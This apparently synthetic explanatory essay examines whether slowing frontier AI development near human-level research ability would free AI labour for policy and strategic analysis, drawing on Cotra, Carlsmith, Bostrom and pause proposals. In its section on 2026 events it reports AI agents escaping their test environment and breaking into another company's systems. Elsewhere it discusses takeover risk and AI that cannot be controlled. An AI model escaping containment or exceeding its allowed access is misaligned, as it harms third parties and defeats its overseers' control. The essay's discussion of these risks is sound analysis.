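# Would a pause in frontier AI development free near-human AI labour for strategic analysis and trusted policy reports?

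## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies lead that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A pause would halt a defined part of it for a limited time, while a slowdown would let AI systems keep becoming more capable, but less quickly. In 2026, company leaders began to call a slowdown "pacing". The usual reason for wanting either is to gain time to make AI safe. Some researchers add that if the slowdown came once AI systems could do most research about as well as skilled people, the systems could help governments and others decide what to do next during that time.

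Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, made a version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. If there were a clear warning that AI had started to accelerate its own development, Cotra would redirect as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from later, stronger systems. She also hopes for a pause at that point, because she thinks twelve months would be too short to get everything in order, and she sees this protective work as what to do during a pause. It includes technical work, such as AI safety research and defences against engineered diseases, and more political work, such as finding compromises that most people can accept or coordinating policy between rivals. Strategic analysis and policy reports belong to the political part.

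### Training a model, running it, and automating the research

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using many thousands of specialised chips, until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model, also on chips, to answer a question or do a task. "AI labour" therefore means inference, and the amount of it depends largely on how many chips are free to run models.

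A frontier developer needs chips both to develop new models and to run existing ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and development and running models for around a billion users.

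Most of the research half of computing goes to experiments, generating artificial data and training models that are never released, rather than to the final training runs that yield products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. They found shares of about 23% and 12% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results, so much of the computing goes into running the model. What a slowdown would free therefore depends on which of these activities it restricts.

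AI models increasingly do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which is called automated AI R&D. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the evidence on two abilities this requires: software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, and research taste, the ability to pick the experiments worth running. The trend in engineering is fairly clear. The length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the same task takes people, has doubled about every seven months. The evidence on taste is more limited. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation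 that measures AI capabilities, AI does over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

Automation of this kind could speed itself up, because better models do better AI research, which produces the next model sooner. If, for example, the first generation of models took twelve months to develop and each later generation took a third less time than the one before, four generations would take about 29 months instead of 48. People call a rapid acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, describes a century of technological progress over just a few years.

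None of this has to happen. If research problems get harder as fast as the AI researchers get better, the two effects cancel, and IFP accepts that full automation might only keep the present trend going. Developers could run short of data. Skill in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to work that is harder to check. Measurements so far disagree. Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster improvement with its Mythos models than with their predecessors, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. In November METR judged that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia, though METR added that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

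### What strategic analysis and policy reports are

Strategic analysis means working out which large choices about AI matter, what each would lead to, and in what order people must make them. Suppose the United States and China are considering a joint limit on automated AI R&D. Each would gain by cheating, so the agreement is worth little unless each can check on the other. An analyst might compare two ways of checking. Intelligence agencies could watch foreign data centres from outside without anyone's permission, but they might miss a great deal. Monitoring equipment inside the data centres might show more, but both countries would have to consent to it, and engineers would first have to build and test it. The analyst would also have to work out the timing. If the equipment takes three years to develop and the agreement might come in two, someone has to fund it before anyone knows whether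 there will be an agreement.

A policy report sets out evidence and options for the people who must decide. Here it could be a ten-page briefing for a congressional committee on what each method would detect, what it would cost, how sure the experts are, and what Congress would need to fund this year. IFP's report is a longer example, with 23 recommendations. They include a consortium to develop verification technology, a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify its use, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for AI testing and expertise.

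Macrostrategy, the broadest kind of strategic analysis, involves finding important issues that nobody has noticed, ranking the known ones, and asking what a good outcome would be. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. The figure is a guess, and it leaves out people who work on narrower AI policy questions in think tanks and governments. Even so, the small size of the field explains much of the argument's appeal. As an example of failure, Cotra imagined a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people that put only 100 of them on AI safety. If the company put that many on macrostrategy, they would probably outnumber all the humans in the field.

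### The six premises

According to the argument, a slowdown would give decision-makers sound strategic analysis and policy reports that they would otherwise lack, in time to use them. This conclusion depends on six assumptions.

1. Governments or companies slow frontier AI development when AI systems are near human level at research.
2. The slowdown leaves AI labour available, so that models keep running and there are chips to run them on.
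3. That labour can do strategic analysis.
4. Someone directs it to that work.
5. The resulting reports are reliable, and decision-makers use them.
6. All of this happens before the decisions that the reports should inform.

The conclusion needs all of these assumptions, as the example of the committee waiting for its briefing on verification shows. AI might write the briefing even without a slowdown, but then the slowdown would deserve no credit, and developers would have every reason to keep using their best systems to build successors. If a slowdown took the models offline, the committee would have only the same few dozen people as before.

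The third premise could fail even if AI were brilliant at research in general, because AI systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder to people. A model that can design a chip for monitoring a data centre might still misjudge what the Chinese government would accept. Even models that are good enough won't help the committee until somebody with access, money and a sense of which questions matter sets them to work and turns their output into something a legislator can use. This step, "capturing labour", is easy to overlook because it looks like administration. Cotra thought that if the AI companies' own plans to use AI for safety failed, the most likely reason would be that the companies never redirected much of the labour.

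Premise 5 covers two failures. A briefing may be accurate but go unread, which wastes the work, or it may be persuasive but contain a serious mistake. The second could be worse than no briefing, since the committee might fund the wrong kind of monitoring and believe the problem solved. The last premise is about the window, the period in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with analysis but not yet too powerful to control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. Even a perfect comparison of verification methods would have little value if the committee received it after voting.

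Even if each of the argument's six premises is likely, it may be unlikely that all of them hold. If the premises were independent and each had a probability of 80%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. For that chance to exceed 50%, each premise would need a probability of at least about 89%.

The steps are not independent, which can change the answer a good deal. Suppose there is an even chance that the US government takes the matter seriously, and that each step has a 95% chance of success if it does and 65% if it does not. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six succeed is now about 41%, because the successes tend to occur together. Other dependencies can lower the joint chance. A stricter slowdown, for example, leaves more time for the reports to arrive but may leave fewer models running to write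 them. It is safer to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and then multiply those estimates.

Even a low combined probability could justify a lot of preparation, since one chance in four of much better advice on decisions of this size would be valuable. But it weakens the case for deferral, which means leaving a question until more and better AI labour can work on it. Forum writers call this "punting". In a comment on *Which questions can't we punt*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader supposed a 50% chance that some strategic question will later get more than a hundred times as much work as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will get no appreciable extra work, perhaps because the intelligence explosion happens in a company that does not do such work. On those numbers, working on the question today keeps half its expected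 value, so the case for waiting is much weaker than the hundredfold figure suggests.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signers later passed 1,300. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The day after the letter was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the difficulty was that no single company could risk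 slowing down alone.

Over the summer OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a remark that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.)

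On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slower growth in capabilities, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with stronger models. He wanted the extra time mainly for alignment research, but also for public deliberation. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk had replied "Dario is right" and that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown.

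These leaders have not asked for a full stop. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that AI legislation in the United States has "largely stalled", though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

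As of 5 December 2026, no law or agreement binds the frontier companies to a slower pace. The only compulsion so far has restricted the use of finished models. Fortune reported that earlier in the year Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that government officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures took AI labour away from customers without limiting work on the next models, which is nearly the opposite of what premises 1 and 2 require.

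## Why slow down near human level, and not earlier or later?

Companies or governments could slow AI development at almost any point. The case for doing it near human level is that a year of delay is worth more then than earlier or later. Earlier systems can't help much with the work that the extra time is for, and later ones may already be too capable to control. Most people who have made this case had AI safety research in mind, and applying it to policy analysis requires further argument.

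### What the extra time is for

Cotra's version, from an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, starts with the share of AI labour that goes into improving AI. Once AI can automate that work, she expects the share to be almost 100% by default, while a complete pause would make it 0%. Governments and companies could also aim for a share in between, such as 50% or 10%, and adjust it as the danger changes.

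Cotra also asks what people would do during a pause. If the companies simply stopped for a year, the same few researchers would face much the same problems at the end. Her answer is to have AI do protective work, which can be a reason to develop it a little further before stopping. For example, if developers could steer progress towards defence against engineered diseases, she thinks it might be worth delaying the pause until AI was much better at such defence, provided it was still not very dangerous.

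The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why the start of an intelligence explosion should matter, since people could use AI on these problems as soon as it was good enough. Cotra mostly agreed, but gave two reasons why it might matter. Little time might remain, so work that produces results quickly would become more important. And AI that excels at AI R&D could help fill the gaps in its own abilities. Cotra expects a large gap in policy design and negotiation, because AI is easiest to train on tasks where success is quickly apparent, such as getting a program to run. Once AI R&D is cheap, developers could use it to build a model that is good at policy design.

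A strict halt would rule out filling the gaps in this way, because making a model better at policy analysis is also AI development. AI would stay at whatever level of policy skill it had when the halt began. Cotra also describes an unlucky case in which AI excels only at AI R&D until shortly before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A pause at that stage would produce no useful policy labour.

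If the transition from automated AI R&D to vastly superhuman AI would take a year by default, Cotra would rather it took ten or twenty, with capabilities rising slowly throughout instead of stopping for one long period. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the one-year version AI is both very useful and controllable for the first three months. A nine-year stop at that level would give people more than nine years of useful labour, but the remaining nine months of development would then go as fast as ever, or perhaps faster, since better chips and training methods could accumulate during the stop. Stretching the whole year evenly to ten would give only two and a half years at the useful level, but seven and a half for what follows. During those years, each generation of AI could help people control the next, as Cotra hopes.

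A gradual climb would be harder to run, though, because someone would have to decide before each step that it is safe, while companies press to take it. With a stop, inspectors can check compliance against a fixed limit.

### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same contest as two feedback loops, in the fourth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The capabilities loop could lead to an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely control to improve methods for building more capable AI safely, methods for judging how dangerous a step would be, and the ability to hold development back. Progress on these makes it safe to use more capable AI, which can then improve them further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Policy analysis would mostly help with holding development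 back. His examples of this kind of help include AI that finds deals between rivals, designs ways to make commitments verifiable, and improves export controls.

But the safety loop doesn't feed itself in quite the same way as the capabilities loop, where more capable AI does better AI research. Better safety methods only make it safe for people to use more capable AI, which has to come from the capabilities loop. If a pause stops the capabilities loop completely, the AI labour stays roughly as good as it was when the pause began, and protective work accumulates at a steady rate.

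To see what this means for Cotra's percentages, suppose AI labour would double every year if all of it worked on improving AI. If only a share *s* does, growth is proportionally slower, so after *t* years there is 2^(*st*) times as much AI labour. One unit of protective work is the amount that all the AI labour at the start could do in a year.

| Share of AI labour spent on improving AI | Protective work over ten years | AI labour after ten years |
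|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 units | unchanged |
| 20% | about 17 units | 4 times as much |
| 50% | about 45 units | 32 times as much |

A slow climb therefore yields more protective work than a full stop of the same length. But the growth in the last column reflects more capable AI as well as more of it, so the extra work is only useful if people can still control the systems at the end. The table also leaves out human labour and computing limits, and counts work as equally useful whenever it arrives.

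Carlsmith calls his version of the window the "sweet spot". In it, AI can radically improve safety methods, risk assessment and restraint, but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If the world will accept only limited restraint, he argues, it should come then, because earlier systems can't help as much and later ones could take over.

The best time to slow down may depend on the kind of work. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research. If so, the best time to slow down for policy work would be earlier than for safety research, and waiting until AI can help with safety research would miss some of the opportunity to use it for policy work.

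Carlsmith himself doubts several parts of this picture. The sweet spot may not exist, or may not last long. Staying there would also be dangerous, because AI at that level could drive rapid progress in capabilities if anyone used it for that. And earlier restraint may not use up the world's capacity for later restraint. It could make later restraint easier, since governments would have practised coordinating and built some of the institutions they need. Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and stop at the last moment, partly because racing builds momentum.

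The last of these doubts is the most damaging for plans that rely on a late slowdown. A government that does nothing until AI is near human level may have no means of slowing it down. Work on monitoring equipment, for example, has to start well before AI reaches that level, even if the slowdown comes later.

### Bostrom's model of when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the timing question mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching then raises life expectancy as long as (1 −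 *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This result is so extreme partly because the choice leaves out waiting. If people wait, safety research can lower the risk, but meanwhile they keep dying of ordinary causes at about 2.5% a year (1 in 40). Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile while it removes more risk than that each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch time is

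*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Another year would then remove less than two percentage points.

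Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate, so Bostrom divides the time into phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in general, is technically ready for use. Phase 2 is a deliberate delay between that moment and deployment at scale. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers will then have the real system. They can test it under controlled conditions, build oversight into it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to slow after they solve the easiest problems.

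One of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the figures in the first three columns below. The last column applies them to a starting risk of 50%.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AGI) | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 21% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | falls slowly |

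The best delay after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, exactly the combined length of phases 2a and 2b. Phase 2a removes about nine percentage points of risk in under four months, and 2b removes another five in a year. The first year of 2c would remove only about one and a half, too little to justify the wait. The best delay is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and three years if it is 80%. At 1%, Bostrom would advise launching at once.

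These short delays depend heavily on the death rate. In the same scenario, again with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would rise from 1.3 years to 6.1 if medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall, because near-AGI systems could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, and a higher rate would shorten the best delay.

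The model also supports speeding up AI development before the pause. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, the best launch date in this scenario comes about eleven months before AGI would have arrived by default. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anyone who uses the model to argue for a late pause therefore has to accept speeding up beforehand too, or explain why that part is wrong.

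### Objections to the model, and ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, human extinction is bad because of the people it kills, and a delay that lets billions die of old age can be nearly as bad. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse, and the deaths during a delay matter less in comparison. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best in that case.

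Most replies to the forum version of the paper attacked this assumption. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want things that Bostrom's count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although AI that obeyed only the powerful could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view.

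The replies weaken the conclusions about how long to pause more than those about when to pause. If future people counted, the early part of Phase 2 would still be the most productive time for safety research, but the best pause might continue long after the rapid gains had ended. The claim about timing depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst. His 70% and 25% figures are illustrative.

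Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. Work might move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempted national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which he counts as a great loss.

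Bostrom finds one version relatively attractive, in which the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. That might cover Phase 2a in the scenario above, but not the year that follows.

### From safety research to policy analysis

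Bostrom's model describes how safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, not how policy reports do. Using it to support a pause for policy analysis would require evidence that policy work would see a similar burst of progress. Some of the burst in safety research comes from being able to examine the finished system, which helps a safety researcher much more than an analyst comparing ways to monitor Chinese data centres. The analyst gains mainly from the system's labour. Policy work might still speed up greatly, but we can't estimate by how much from the 70% and 25% figures.

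The analysis would also have to change decisions. Researchers can alter a model within days of finding a fault, but a congressional committee might not hold a hearing within the 0.3 years of Phase 2a. Bostrom similarly says that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect their decisions. If policy work takes longer than safety research to produce benefits, the best pause for policy purposes would be longer than his figures suggest.

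Access is another difficulty. Bostrom's pause holds back deployment, so the developer would have the new system while most of the world would not. Analysts in governments and think tanks would need special permission to use it, or have to work with older models. Releasing the new system and delaying its successor would suit them better, but the release would come before the developer had finished making the system safe, which is what Bostrom wants the pause to prevent.

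### Plan A and the case for halting earlier

Two detailed proposals put the stopping point at very different levels. The later one is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, which correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The new scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

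Capabilities keep rising for several years under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary of the plan that development pauses in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI". Cotra used nearly the same term for AI that outperforms the best human experts at any task they could do remotely from a computer. Such AI is well beyond near-human AI labour, which is only about as good as skilled professionals at many tasks. Plan A would therefore give policy analysts much better help than the argument requires, but it would pause at a more dangerous level of capability.

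The analysts would also have more to analyse. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI population in the scenario doubles once or twice a year, and economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33. A report could then be out of date within months. A slowdown in AI capabilities would not slow everything policymakers have to deal with, and they could still have less time per decision than they have now.

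Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind it, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out, but considers every alternative worse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping much sooner. It is a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders favour a long global halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and monitors runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

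The draft restricts research as well as training. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year as researchers have found better methods. If that continued for five years, a training run at the computing limit would achieve what once required 3⁵, or 243, times as much computing. A limit on computing alone would therefore allow capabilities to keep rising, possibly quickly.

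Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait until AI is near human level. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should leave a wide margin. Chips will spread, and states may build secret data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. They also doubt that a short pause with AI help would solve alignment. Early human-level systems may not be good enough at alignment research, and people may not be able to trust or control them. More capable systems would be more likely to succeed, but also more dangerous.

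Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier halt gives up better AI help. Policy analysts would have the models available at the halt, not the better ones they could have had later. This loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people are still learning to use existing models. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

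Advocates of a long halt also need to answer Cotra's question about what people would do with the time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed raising human intelligence so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence later. A Plan A author replied that this was almost impossible for most of the population in under 30 years. If he is right, people today would have to do most of the thinking for a generation, with the AI they had when the halt began.

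Stopping too late is a more serious mistake than stopping too early, because governments may lose control of AI for good. If they stop too early, they get weaker help from AI but can still raise the limit. That favours the earlier halt, at least for anyone who thinks control could fail without much warning. Kokotajlo's 15% is also higher than the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

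The comparison is less clear if the agreement might collapse, as Scher and colleagues admit theirs could. If an early halt broke down after five years, the race would resume from a lower level of AI capability, but people would have spent those years with weaker AI help. If Plan A broke down in the late 2030s, the world might be far better prepared but also much closer to superintelligence. Which collapse would be worse depends on how much the AI labour had achieved by then, so the case for a later stop relies on the benefits it is supposed to deliver.

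An early halt that began in December 2026 would give up less than one in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote, because analysts would have much better models. But Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, and AI now does a growing share of that research. They argue that once AI can do a substantial part of it, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Controls on inference could restrict the AI labour that policy analysts need.

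## Would a slowdown leave AI labour free for this work?

A slowdown could leave nearly all or almost none of today's AI labour available for policy analysis, depending on what it restricts. Governments or companies could limit the training of new models, limit automated AI R&D, delay the use of each new model in building the next, or shut down computing capacity. Only a shutdown would necessarily take existing models away from their users.

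| Restriction | Computing capacity | Existing models | Work they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training new models | Keeps running, and some training chips become free | Stay in use | Anything, including AI research |
| Limit on automated AI R&D | Keeps running, and chips that ran AI researchers become free | Stay in use | Anything except the restricted research |
| Delay before a new model may help build the next | Keeps running, with few chips freed | Stay in use | Anything, but the new model may not work on its successors |
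| Shutdown of computing capacity | Stops, wholly or partly | Go offline or serve fewer users | Little or nothing |

### Limits on training new models

Developers can train and run models on mostly the same chips, so a training limit would free some chips for inference. How many depends on what counts as training. If the limit covered only final training runs, which took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, the company could use the freed chips for more experiments. A limit would have to cover experiments and synthetic data generation too to free most of the research computing.

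Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a conditional limit on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The limits could rise as confidence in safety improves and people's own abilities grow, but OpenAI has not said exactly where the thresholds should be.

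Amodei's proposals are similar in this respect. In September, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators with employee-like access to confirm that they had done so. Democratic countries would then set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress before seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. The law he outlined in November includes capability thresholds. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), companies could not train or deploy a model past a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Government or licensed testers could also block internal training.

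Existing models would stay in use under both plans, and training could continue below the threshold. Such a ceiling might yield more labour for policy work than a ban on all training, because models keep getting cheaper to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Better hardware explains part of the fall, and better software explains a substantial part. Developers at the ceiling could keep training cheaper models of the same ability, so the same chips would do more work each year. A ban on all training would prevent much of this gain. But companies could also use the extra labour to prepare stronger models for when the ceiling rises.

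### Limits on automated AI R&D

Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group suggests that policymakers consider requiring safety measures before automated research continues, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It also suggests that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause specific AI R&D workloads.

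Suppose a company has ten thousand copies of a model testing changes to its training methods. If a regulator paused that work, the chips and the copies would be free for other work, and all other uses of the model could continue. Human researchers could still develop new models, though more slowly.

A limit of this kind would free more labour each month, because AI is taking over more of the research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As that share rises, the company would also lose more by complying.

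AI research is hard to tell from other work. A copy that speeds up a training program does much the same thing as one that speeds up a bank's software. Inspectors would need to see the tasks as well as the chips to tell them apart. A regulator who couldn't do that might cap all inference, or require a permit for every large job. Those rules would also restrict a think tank that wanted to use thousands of copies to compare ways of monitoring data centres.

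Chan and colleagues also suggest confining some automated research systems to isolated networks, so they can't escape or leak sensitive results. Policy analysts would get little from those copies, since their work needs current information from outside. The company could run other copies for the analysts outside those networks.

### A delay before a new model helps build the next

The "speed limit" in Amodei's November essay is a waiting period during which developers could not use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. He suggested 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

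Anthropic's 14-day commitment rules out only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and dismisses 14 days as inadequate. Safety and security staff can use the new model from the first day, and policy analysts could too if the company let them.

The wait would free few chips, though, because older models could keep using them for AI research. It would free the newest model's time. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep its newest model off AI R&D for about 12% of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would keep it off for 50–75%.

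Outside analysts might still have no access to a new model during the wait. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. If a model's release takes longer than the wait, the company can already use the model for AI research again by the time outsiders get it.

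### A shutdown of computing capacity

Switching off data centres is the surest way to stop dangerous work on them, but it also stops all other work there. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have not proposed it as a way of pacing AI, and pausing individual workloads, an option in Chan and colleagues' paper, would make it less necessary. Governments might still resort to it in an emergency, for example if AI agents escaped and nobody could tell which data centres they were using. Officials would then need analysis urgently and have very little AI to help with it.

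A partial shutdown could also leave no capacity for policy work. If a government switched off half of a developer's chips, the developer could stop its research and use the remaining chips to keep serving all its paying customers. Research would stop, as it would under a strict training limit, but without freeing any chips for other work.

### How much labour could one developer free?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which is still the latest such estimate for any frontier developer. Research had a larger share in 2024. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training computing and $1.8 billion on inference that year, plus $1 billion on research computing spread over several years.

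Chan and colleagues convert computing capacity into an equivalent number of researchers. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and they treat that output as one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10¹³ tokens a day equals the work of about 20 million researchers. Since the number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

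Applying this to a slowdown takes four more assumptions:

- OpenAI's computing is still split evenly, as in 2025.
- Its research chips can run models as efficiently as its inference chips do, so they could also generate 10¹³ tokens a day.
- Final training runs still take 10% of research computing, as in 2024.
- A model needs as many tokens for a day's worth of policy analysis as for a day's worth of AI research, and does both as well as a skilled person.

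If a slowdown frees a share *f* of the research computing, the number of researcher-equivalents is *f* × 10¹³ / 500,000.

| What stops | *f* | Researcher-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10% | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| Half of all research computing | 50% | 10 million | 1 million to 100 million |
| All research computing | 100% | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |

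An estimate made in a different way is also in the millions. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* starts from the supply of memory for AI chips and estimates that the chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The table's figures may also be out of date and too low. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

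The assumption about policy analysis is the weakest of the four. The 500,000-token figure comes from research tasks with measurable results, and nobody can similarly score a judgement about what the Chinese government would accept. Each added copy also helps less than the one before. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Two million copies of a model would probably share many of the same blind spots.

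But even a heavy discount leaves a lot of labour. Suppose policy analysis takes a hundred times as many tokens per useful day of work, because people throw away most drafts and have models check the rest many times. Stopping only the final training runs would then free the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, compared with the dozens of people who do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI.

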